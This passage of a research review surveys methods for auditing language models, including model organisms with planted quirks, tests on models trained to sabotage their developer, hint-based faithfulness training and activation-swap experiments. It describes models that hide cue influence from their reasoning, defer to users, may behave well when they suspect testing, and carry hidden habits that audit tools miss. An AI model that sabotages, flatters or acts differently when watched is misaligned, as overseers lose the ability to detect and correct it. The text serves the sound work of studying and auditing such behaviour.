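The remaining difference in activations usually showed what subject a model had been trained on. For one model with invented beliefs about baking, the difference translated into words like "culinary". When the researchers added it to the model's activations during a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about a method for baking cakes. An AI agent with this information identified the general subject of training for 91% of 33 models. An agent that could only talk to the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

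Minder and colleagues think the cause is a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can predict the texts slightly better by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the activation along $\bar{\delta}_j$ with the original model's value. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the cake texts and similar training data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. One would expect this if the constant signal helped only with the narrow data. The third model had changed so much in training that almost any replacement disrupted it.

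Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no such trace. A tool could therefore do very well on narrowly trained model organisms by detecting a trace that most deployed models lack. Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the trace considerably, and when there was as much unrelated text as original data, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. But some models also learned the planted facts less well, so it was unclear how much the trace weakened because the training was more realistic and how much because the models had learned less.

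### The model organism lottery

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, separated the two by comparing models that had the same habit to about the same degree. They used three harmless quirks: belief in eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian dishes when food comes up, and a tendency to mention submarines in military contexts. Their base models were OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, which are small by current standards. They gave each quirk to each base model by seven training methods:

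- **Integrated preference training.** OLMo's developers published its training data, so the researchers could repeat the stage in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, with some of the pairs altered to fit the quirk.
- **Later preference training.** A finished model learns from new pairs of answers, with or without an equal amount of unrelated data.
- **Conversations.** A finished model learns from examples of the quirk, again with or without unrelated data.
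- **Documents.** A finished model learns from invented articles, advertisements and similar texts that contain the quirk, also in both versions.

This gives 42 models. Another 19 repeat some of the combinations, but with the training data in a different order or from a different source, for a total of 61.

The researchers then made 96 more organisms by distillation. Each student started as a fresh copy of the other base model and learned the quirk from conversations written by a teacher. The teacher was either one of the trained organisms or a model with the quirk described in its prompt.

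To match the strength of each quirk across its versions, the researchers adjusted the amount and speed of training and measured how often each model showed its quirk on prompts that should trigger it. The rates were roughly 30% for the cake facts, 12% for Italian food and 75% for submarines. With few exceptions, trained versions of a quirk were within six percentage points of the integrated version. On unrelated prompts, they showed the quirk at most 1% of the time. The researchers also checked whether a language model could guess the quirk from ordinary output. It rarely could, but it often succeeded with the submarine models trained on documents, so the researchers left those out of the main comparison.

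They tried four ways of reading the models, mostly by comparing each one with a version from before the quirk:

- An activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about activations, described the difference.
- Steering added the average difference to the activations, and another language model guessed the quirk from the resulting text.
- The logit lens turned the difference into words, and the score was the probability of words related to the quirk.
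- The Jacobian lens did the same with a correction for how representations change between layers.

Sparse autoencoders gave so little usable signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

How easily a quirk could be read varied widely between training methods, even though the models behaved alike. Integrated preference training gave the lowest or second-lowest scores with the oracle and with steering for nearly every quirk and base model. The other methods had no stable ranking. A method that produced a readable model for one quirk could produce an unreadable one for another quirk, or with a different base model or reading method. Students were even harder to read. The table gives the average accuracy of activation oracles.

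| Models | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| All trained organisms | 41.1% |
| Students of teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Organisms from integrated preference training | 10.8% |
| Students of teachers with later preference training | 6.0% |
| Students of teachers with integrated preference training | 4.8% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training texts have an unnatural style, which leaves a mark on the model. A student model trained on the teacher's normal-sounding answers may therefore pick up the quirk without the mark.

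Adding unrelated data did not reliably fix the problem. In eight comparisons with the oracle on OLMo models, it made the quirk clearly harder to read in two, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in four. Submarine models trained on newly generated data were generally harder to read than those trained on existing data. Changing the order of the data had little effect, but the researchers tested this only on the cake quirk, which was hard to read in most versions and so left little room for the scores to differ.

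Some of the low scores may be due to the prompts rather than the tools, because the oracle read activations from prompts unrelated to the quirk. A model that prefers Italian dishes need not represent Italy while answering a question about taxes, and if it doesn't, even a perfect tool would find nothing. High scores on such prompts may partly reflect the same constant signal that Minder and colleagues found. An organism's label describes its behavior but, unlike a Tracr program, doesn't specify where or how the model represents that behavior.

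The study's billion-parameter models are also probably too small for sophisticated deception, and two models that show a quirk equally often can still differ in how they show it. These limits make it hard to predict the exact numbers for larger models. The central finding still seems solid, because the study has many examples of equally strong behaviours that differ greatly in readability, and such examples are enough to support it.

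### The case for better organisms

Model organisms remain useful because, without a planted behaviour, researchers can't tell whether an audit that found nothing missed something. Researchers can also use them to test a complete audit, as Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did with Anthropic's procedure for checking models before release. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two harmless ones. The sabotaging models had not learned to hide what they were doing, so the test was easy, but failing it would have been alarming. The harmless models also tested for false positives, which AuditBench's scoring does not do, although two models are too few to estimate a rate.

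When building organisms, Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. Given the mixed results of the lottery study, this looks like a sensible precaution but not enough to make an organism realistic. Both Sheshadri and colleagues and Szablewski and colleagues want each tool tested on organisms made with several training methods, because nobody knows which method best resembles how a dangerous habit would arise on its own.

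Szablewski and colleagues also ask developers to match how often different versions show a behaviour, and to report the rate. AuditBench didn't match these rates, so models trained on documents may have been easier to audit partly because they showed their habits more often. The researchers recommend using students of preference-trained teachers as hard test cases. Making them takes far less computing power than repeating a stage of the original training. The researchers expect quirks from even earlier stages of training to be harder to detect, but haven't tested this.

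Even a well-made model organism has a behaviour that somebody chose and could describe in a sentence. Behaviours that arise in ordinary training may be harder to describe so simply. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested three tools on such behaviours and found that none did better than the transcript alone.

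## Changing the prompt or the activations and measuring the effect

When a behaviour arises in ordinary training, researchers have no record of its causes to check an explanation against, but they can still change the input and see what the model does. If a chatbot tells a user to look for a missing key in their sister's bag, researchers can delete the sentence about the sister from the prompt and ask again. They don't need to know where the key is. An explanation of the first answer usually implies something about the second, which they can observe directly.

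### Predicting the answer to a changed question

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) judge a model's explanation by whether it helps people predict what the model does on altered inputs. They call this counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to also answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers "no", the explanation misdescribed how the model handles such questions.

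A plausible explanation can fail this test. GPT-4 said it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority Morocco don't commonly eat pork. But it answered "no" when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there.

To measure this, Chen and colleagues had language models write several related questions for each explanation. Annotators decided what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. Precision is the share of implied answers that turn out to be right:

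$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\left[h_e(x') = o_{x'}\right]$$

Here $C^*$ is the set of questions for which the explanation $e$ implies an answer, $h_e(x')$ is the implied answer to question $x'$, and $o_{x'}$ is the model's actual answer. The term in the sum is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% when it wrote them before answering and 84% when it wrote them afterwards. Precision barely correlated with how plausible people found an explanation (about 0.02), although different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other (about 0.38). Training a model on human approval may therefore make its explanations more convincing without making them more precise.

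Precision also depends on what the reader knows. If an explanation states that omnivores can use chopsticks, a reader who knows that pigs are omnivores will expect the model to answer "yes" for pigs. A model that doesn't take pigs to be omnivores can answer "no" and still follow its own explanation. A precision of 80% also means little until we know how well people would have guessed without the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore collects predictions before and after the reader sees the explanation, to measure how much it improves them.

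### Planting a hint

Researchers can make the test easier to score by adding a possible cause themselves. In the hint setting, they ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the answer changes, the cue caused the change, and an explanation that omits the cue is incomplete. If the answer stays the same, an explanation that attributes the answer to the professor's opinion is wrong.

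In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) used this setting to train models to write more faithful reasoning. A second language model, the simulator, read the reasoning and predicted what the first model would answer without the cue. Training rewarded reasoning that led to correct predictions. When the reasoning led to a wrong prediction, the model rewrote it to state the cue's influence and then learned from the rewritten version.

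In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last donut and added that it probably wasn't. After training, the model wrote in its reasoning that the act was inconsiderate but that it would adopt the user's view, and it answered "no". The model still deferred to the user, but a reader could now see this from its reasoning.

Plain accuracy would be misleading here because most cues have no effect. The cues used in training changed the answers of the model gpt-oss-120b 35% of the time, so a simulator that always predicted "no change" would be right in 65% of cases. Hase and Potts instead used the geometric mean of two rates:

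$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{share of influenced answers detected} \times \text{share of uninfluenced answers cleared}}$$

A simulator that never detects influence scores zero.

Training raised the G-mean for planted cues by about 35 points. In separate runs, Hase and Potts trained models on more general changes to a question, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most, and the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The two gains are not strictly comparable because they use different metrics. But Hase and Potts also saw no transfer between the two kinds of training, which is better evidence that success with planted cues doesn't carry over to more general changes.

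Even a small change in the type of hint altered the effect of training. Training raised Qwen3-235B's G-mean from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. The model may have learned to report one familiar kind of influence, which would be much less useful than learning to report whatever influenced it.

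### Finding causes that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to run such experiments on behaviours that nobody planted. It has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** A second language model looks for unexpected behaviours that occur in at least 30% of the answers to a prompt. For each one, it writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour.
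3. **Investigate.** An agent tries to find the cause by editing the prompt 5 to 15 times. After each edit, the model under study gives 30 new answers, and another model applies the same yes-or-no question to all of them.
4. **Verify.** A judge, also a language model, rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers drop the weakly supported ones.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script with a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds the result down and adds `min`. `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The agent suspected that the parameter names caused the error and tested several alternatives.

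| Version of the prompt | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original, with `max` and `min` | 87% (26 of 30) |
| Parameters renamed `a` and `b` | 3% (1 of 30) |
| Only `max` renamed, to `a` | about 17% |
| Only `min` renamed, to `offset` | about 7% |
| Parameters renamed `upper` and `lower` | about 57% |
| Original function without the rest of the script | about 93% |
| Original names, with a comment on what they do | about 73% |

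The error evidently comes from the pair of names, which suggests a lower and an upper limit. The rest of the script does not contribute to it, and even a comment with the correct explanation hardly helps.

CHIVE also found causes that a model's written reasoning left out. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its reasoning mentioned the show's popularity. When the agent moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 answers.

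The agent's written explanations may still be incomplete or partly wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured outcomes as correct answers. They turn each outcome into a claim that a certain edit changes how often the behaviour occurs. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15. They discard the claims in between.

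The wide gap is sensible, because chance alone can produce sizeable differences between two sets of 30 answers. For a behaviour that occurs half the time, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.13,$$

or 13 points. A change of 50 points is almost certainly real, while a change of 15 is hard to tell from no change. The cost is that the test excludes causes with a moderate effect.

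### Edits that change too much or too little

Even a real effect can be hard to interpret when an edit changes several things at once. Deleting the sentence about the sister removes her habit of putting things in her bag, but it also shortens the user's message and removes the only other person from it. To test the habit alone, a researcher could write that she puts everything on a shelf. In CHIVE, the agent sometimes changed other things by accident, especially in long prompts. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model flag such edits, and removed about 10% of the claims for this reason.

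Some behaviours change after almost any edit. The heroine of a generated story may be called Sarah with one wording of the prompt and Anna with another. A researcher who changed the story's setting might conclude that the setting determined the name, when almost any other edit would have had a similar effect. To catch these cases, an agent redid each edit using only its description, so the wording could differ. About 10% of the claims failed this check. A third filter, which was much stricter, removed claims with a vague mechanism. For Gemma, filtering the claims and balancing true and false ones reduced their number from 4,433 to 1,294.

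An edit without an effect doesn't prove that the edited feature was irrelevant. If the user's message also mentions that the sister borrowed the key last week, deleting either sentence may leave the chatbot's answer unchanged because the other is enough. In the `randomNum` experiments, the agent tested edits to one name and to both, and so found that the two names work together. With only 5 to 15 edits per behaviour, it can't test many combinations.

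### Three tools without uplift

Karvonen and colleagues used the Gemma claims to test three tools that read activations: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder. A predictor agent received a transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could use one of the tools up to five times. The text-only baseline was the same agent without a tool.

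The table gives each agent's AUROC, the probability that the agent rates a randomly chosen true claim higher than a randomly chosen false one (0.5 for random guessing).

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
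| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's score, and two clearly lowered Gemini's. The result was the same for a second target model, for claims the filters had removed, and for different limits on tool use. Karvonen and colleagues also let Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the instructions for each tool, without success.

To find out why, they examined the natural language autoencoder's output for 479 edits that had changed a behaviour. The output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but it explicitly stated that one caused the other for only three edits (0.6%). A search of the output at every position in the transcripts found such statements for only 1.2% of edits, so the low rate wasn't simply due to where the agent had looked.

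Weaker clues were more common, appearing for 47% of the edits that had an effect and 30% of those that had none. But the transcript already contained nearly all of this information, and adding the clues to the baseline's predictions raised the AUROC by 0.001.

The autoencoder sometimes helped. Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt said the chatbot must reply in natural language. Nothing in the autoencoder's output referred to whether a model can generate text, so the agent lowered its estimate of the claim's probability from 0.50 to 0.25, and the edit had no effect. In other cases, the same reasoning misled the agent. With the autoencoder, its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had one.

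In the auditing games, by contrast, similar tools helped investigators find planted habits. A planted habit often appears in the activations as a topic that is missing from the prompt, so it stands out. In the CHIVE cases, the cause is in the prompt, where the agent can already see it, but the agent needs to know which of the many things in the prompt made the difference. The tools rarely provide that information, either because activations don't contain it or because current tools fail to extract it.

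It is also unclear how much the tools could have improved the score. The agents could read activations but not change them or edit the prompt, since that would have amounted to running the experiment. Some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running it, so the highest achievable score is unknown. If it is close to 0.82, even an excellent tool would show no uplift. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because, on a model that reasons before answering, the tools still gave no uplift when the researchers kept only claims for which the baseline's predictions were uncertain.

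### Asking the model about itself

A model might predict its own reactions better than an outside agent can. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to answer whether a given edit would change their behaviour. Both became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 was when given the same transcripts. They also improved in the hint setting, although their training included no hints. The varied CHIVE cases therefore seem to be better training material than planted cues.

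The improvement might come from privileged access, meaning information about a model's internal state that only the model itself can use. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data about Qwen, and then both on identical data about Llama. If privileged access helped, each model should have predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, but neither did. The trained models had apparently learned how the target model tends to behave, which another model can learn equally well.

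*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the opposite. Its researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behaviour, partly with data made by CHIVE's method. They tested whether it could detect behaviours such as flattery, lying and cheating on coding tasks. Qwen's average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.684 and 0.647 for two larger models trained on the same data about Qwen.

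Privileged access may not explain all of this large gap. Another outside model scored 0.828 by reading the transcripts, with no special training. The training may therefore have worked badly for the two larger models, or even harmed them. The comparison also ran in only one direction, whereas Karvonen and colleagues had each model predict the other. The researchers ask whether their model is introspecting or has merely learned to model its own behaviour.

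### Swapping part of an activation

Researchers can also change the activations inside the network. Copying a whole activation from the flowerpot story into the bag story may change the answer to "flowerpot", but the activation also contains much other information. To find the part that represents the key's location, researchers swap only some of the activation.

The simplest version swaps the activation's value along one direction. Let $h_A$ be the activation from the flowerpot run, $h_B$ the activation from the bag run, and $v$ a direction of length 1. The new activation is

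$$h_{\text{new}} = h_B + \big((h_A - h_B)\cdot v\big)\,v.$$

After the swap, the activation matches the flowerpot run along $v$ and the bag run in every other respect. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, a way to find suitable directions, in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). The method starts with a direction and adjusts it step by step until the swap changes the output as intended.

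This optimization can find a direction that works for the wrong reason, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show with a tiny network. It takes a number $x$, computes the hidden values $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs

$$0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3 = x.$$

The value $h_1$ varies with the input but can't affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The value $h_2$ could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant. Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output.

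Suppose the input is 1, and researchers swap in values from a run with input 5. Swapping $h_3$ gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5, as expected. Now suppose they swap along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, which is $v = (1/\sqrt{2}, 1/\sqrt{2}, 0)$. The two runs differ along this direction only because of $h_1$, but the swap spreads the difference over both values and gives $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$ again, even though $h_3$ is still 1, because the effect came through a pathway that the network never normally uses. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, since the swap only seems to have found where the network stores its input.

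Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, when it completed sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go shopping, John hands over some milk, and the text stops just before the recipient's name, "Mary". Earlier research had indicated that the model uses the order of the two names, and had located this signal. They searched for it in the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its results) and inside an MLP layer, a processing step that seemed to contribute little to the task.

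One experiment swapped activations between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% means that the model no longer prefers either name on average, and a reduction above 100% means that it prefers the wrong one on average.

| Part swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
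| MLP layer: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP layer: same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP layer: whole activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP layer, removing the part that can't influence the output eliminated most of the effect. Swapping the layer's whole activation even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks.

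Such illusions are probably easy to find in MLP layers. This layer has 3,072 internal values, which the network compresses to 768 before any other part can use them, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions are disconnected from the rest of the network. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

### The dispute over the illusion

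Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion" and consider such pathways facts about the network that a good method should find. They also show that the check can reject a correct answer. In the tiny network, lowering $h_2$ by 1 and raising $h_3$ by 2 leaves the output unchanged, so even the direction of $h_3$ has a disconnected part. Removing that part makes the swap give an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so $h_3$ looks like an illusion.

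Wu and colleagues criticize the measure used in the experiments because the preference for the right name can halve without changing the answer, as when its probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. Changing the direction in the MLP layer changed only 4.2% of answers, which they would have treated as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several parts of a network often contribute to one answer, so a part matters if changing it removes almost half of the preference, even if that alone can't change the answer.

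Makelov and colleagues also found directions that changed answers, such as one that made GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But they learned each direction from a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only force one particular answer and probably wouldn't work for other facts.

The reply shows that removing the disconnected part is not a decisive test, but it doesn't explain away the result for the whole MLP activation, which doesn't depend on how anyone divides the direction. The layer could still contain two signals about the order of the names that exactly cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that this would happen in layer after layer. Both groups agree that, in practice, this MLP layer gives the model almost no information about the order of the names.

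Later work suggests that the problem is broader. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), Grant and colleagues show that several popular interventions often produce activations that don't occur naturally. Many of these are harmless, but some activate hidden pathways. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) questions even the direction in the residual stream that had passed the checks. Swapping only that direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, more than the 123.6% from swapping the whole activation. The rest of the activation may partly counteract the signal, in which case the direction is real but the swap exaggerates its effect. Some exaggeration is expected because the optimization rewards large effects.

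Researchers have responded with stricter controls. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports only how much a learned swap's effect exceeds that of simpler swaps, including swaps along random directions. It also tests the learned swap on kinds of text it was not fitted to. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) builds a benchmark by adding to real models pathways that have no effect on the benchmark's ordinary prompts. Researchers know that an intervention is misleading if it works through one of these pathways, so they can score methods for detecting such cases. The answer is again planted, and pathways that arise in ordinary training may look different.

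### A cause is not a belief

Even a clean experiment may leave open what the model represents. In one CHIVE case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers on the video platform Twitch set for themselves, without naming a channel. Gemma called a tool to look up the goals of the channel "xqc", a name that appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of a different tool. When the researchers changed the default to a made-up name, the behaviour disappeared, so Gemma had been copying the name from that setting.

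At the name's tokens, the natural language autoencoder's output often referred to examples of famous streamers. The predictor agent wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that the default didn't matter. But xqc is a famous streamer, and Gemma may well have represented the name that way. The output would then describe Gemma's belief correctly but mislead readers about the cause of its behaviour. The experiment can't settle how Gemma represented the name, because changing the default reveals only where the name came from.

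Some beliefs affect a model's behaviour, but researchers cannot test for them with an edit that changes nothing else. For example, a model may behave well because it suspects that it is being tested. To check this, researchers would have to remove whatever made it suspicious and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the model is suspicious because the whole scenario seems artificial, they would have to write a different scenario, and the model might then behave differently for many other reasons.

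## Language models as annotators of states and features

Editing a prompt can show what changes a chatbot's answer, but not where the user's key is or what a feature inside the network represents. Researchers often use a second language model to label these. For example, it might read the message about the drawer and the tidy sister and label the key's location "probably in the sister's bag". The researchers then treat this label as correct. The method is inexpensive and works on any text, but the annotator makes mistakes, and a probe trained on its labels can learn them.

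### A probe that copies the annotator

Suppose an annotator labels the location of the key in 1,000 stories and gets 100 wrong. Each of those 100 stories contains a sentence like "Ana moves it to the bag", in which "it" means the key but the annotator takes it to mean the tea. Suppose also that one probe reads the key's true location from the activations, while another has learned to predict the annotator's label.

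| Probe | Agreement with the annotator | Right about the key |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the true location | 90% | 100% |
| Copies the annotator | 100% | 90% |

The researchers see only the middle column, so they would choose the worse probe.

This happens because the mistakes follow a pattern. If the annotator made its 100 mistakes at random, no probe could predict them in new stories. For a question with two possible answers, a probe that is right with probability $p$ would then score on average

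$$0.9\,p + 0.1\,(1 - p) = 0.1 + 0.8\,p.$$

A perfect probe would score 90% and one with 90% accuracy would score 82%, so the ranking would still be correct.

If the model under study was trained on similar text, it is quite likely to misread "it" in the same way. The copying probe would then at least match what the model represents.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) describes probes trained to detect invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. To produce the training labels, Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each item and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. Against these labels, a linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a baseline that measures how much the meaning of the model's text varies between samples.

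A person who independently searched the web agreed with 84% of 50 labels, but with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to just over 90%. In a second test, the annotating model found 729 of 904 errors (80.6%) planted in paraphrased Wikipedia passages and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

Some of these mistakes may well follow a pattern. Obeso and colleagues counted names labelled "insufficient information" as invented, so a real but obscure name could get the wrong label, and a probe that only detects obscurity would score higher than it should. The best evidence that their probes detect more than obscurity is that they also detected wrong answers to maths problems, where the labels don't depend on what a web search finds.

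Later work that reuses published labels also reuses their mistakes. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) trained its probes on the same Claude-made labels, so the probes could inherit the labels' errors. The effect of wrong labels can be small, though. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that some of its stored labels marked correct answers as incorrect. Correcting them changed one miss rate from 79.7% to 77.9%, and no other reported figure changed more.

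### Writing down a whole world

An annotator can also describe an entire environment, including its objects, rules and possible states. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of this a language model can infer from trajectories, which list an agent's actions and what it observed after each one, without rewards or a description of the environment. The paper then compares the model's account with the real environment.

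In a world of stacked blocks, the model correctly inferred that there were six blocks and that the agent could pick them up, put them down, and see only one stack at a time. In a grid world with a locked door, it usually identified the key and how the door opened. But it tended to mistake the agent's marker for part of the scenery, and it never recognized lava as dangerous, understandably, since it had no information about rewards. It also failed to identify Minesweeper, once suggesting a card-matching game instead. A reader who couldn't check these descriptions against the real environments would have had little reason to trust the correct description of the blocks more than the mistaken suggestion of a card game.

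Six and colleagues used a stricter check when a model, this time given a description of the task, wrote the environment as a program. For the blocks, they compared the program with the real environment on all 423,360 state-action combinations. The agent used an exactly correct program in 63% of test episodes. In the other 37%, the program always mistakenly made the gripper reappear at the opposite end of the row when it moved past one end, instead of staying put. The recorded episodes didn't settle what happens there, so the model had to guess. The mistake affected a sixth of the combinations, and the agent earned no reward in any of those episodes.

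In the lava world, half of the final programs were wrong, but the agents that used them earned almost as much reward as the others (an average of 0.457 compared with 0.514). The wrong programs prevented the agent from entering lava, whereas in the real environment it can enter, which ends the episode. This error doesn't affect an agent that avoids lava anyway.

Most real environments are too large to compare state by state, but researchers can replay an agent's actions in them. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model simulate a text game, telling an agent what happened after each action. They then repeated the agent's actions in the real game. One version of the simulator only continued the conversation, while the other looked up rules and examples extracted from recorded games and kept track of the current state.

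| Game and simulator | Success in the simulation | Success when replayed in the real game | Success when playing the real game directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, plain prompting | 97% | 3% | 93% |
| ALFWorld, with extracted rules and state | 88% | 85% | 93% |
| SciWorld, plain prompting | 92.5% | 45% | 85% |
| SciWorld, with extracted rules and state | 87.5% | 60% | 85% |

In one case, the agent used a "put" command that the real game doesn't support. The plainly prompted simulator's output described the object as in place, and its later output was consistent with this, so the agent completed a task it had never completed in the real game. Checking the simulator's output for contradictions would not have revealed the problem.

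Many scenarios exist only as text, so there is no environment in which to replay them. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to turn written scenarios into formal descriptions of who can do what and with what consequences. The researchers wrote their own reference descriptions for nine simple games. Of the 135 model-written versions of these games, 134 ran without internal errors and all 135 passed an automated checklist of required content, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The average F1 score for matching the reference's structure was 0.366.

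Some of the differences were real mistakes, such as when Claude Opus 5 added bid amounts to a game whose instructions ruled them out. But the score also penalizes a description that only splits one state into two. Agreement varied more between games than between models, which suggests that some games have several reasonable descriptions. In another set of scenarios, naming the country changed the structure that most models produced but hardly changed the checklist scores.

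### Explaining where a feature fires

Annotators also describe the features of sparse autoencoders, which can number in the millions. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trace the usual method to work by Bills and colleagues from 2023 on individual neurons:

1. Researchers run the network on a large collection of text and record where the feature is active.
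2. A language model, the explainer, reads some of these passages and writes a short explanation, such as "household objects".
3. Another model, the simulator, gets the explanation and further passages, and predicts how active the feature is at each token.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations $\hat a_t$ and the recorded ones $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

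Suppose that in "Ana puts the key in the drawer" a feature has the value 6 at "key", 2 at "drawer" and 0 elsewhere. The simulator might predict 8 at both "key" and "drawer" from the explanation "household objects", for a score of 0.86. It might predict 8 at "key" alone from the explanation "keys", for a higher score of 0.94, although this explanation doesn't cover the feature's value at "drawer".

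Simulation takes a lot of compute, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced tests that take less. In detection, a model reads the explanation and decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it decides whether the marked words in a passage are the ones that activate it. The model's answers can be checked against recorded activations, but these tests don't show whether a feature affects the output. Another of the new tests, intervention scoring, changes the feature and evaluates the effect. It can explain features that the other methods miss.

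### Similar scores without training

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random weights. In many settings, explanations of the autoencoders' features got similar fuzzing scores for the trained and random models. As a control, they fed a trained model a new random vector each time a word occurred, so that even the word's identity was lost. Scores then fell to roughly chance.

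Explanations of features from random networks may score highly because a random network still responds to "key" in a recognizable way. An autoencoder can therefore learn a feature for that word, and "fires on the word key" is an accurate explanation of it. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in trained networks but stayed tied to one or a few words in random ones, and this difference does not raise the scores. The scores distinguished trained from random networks better in small models. Autoencoders on random networks also did much worse in the board-game experiments, because few useful facts about a board can be inferred from a single move.

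Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The comparison is a little less damning because, in one version, training could still turn each feature's direction by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

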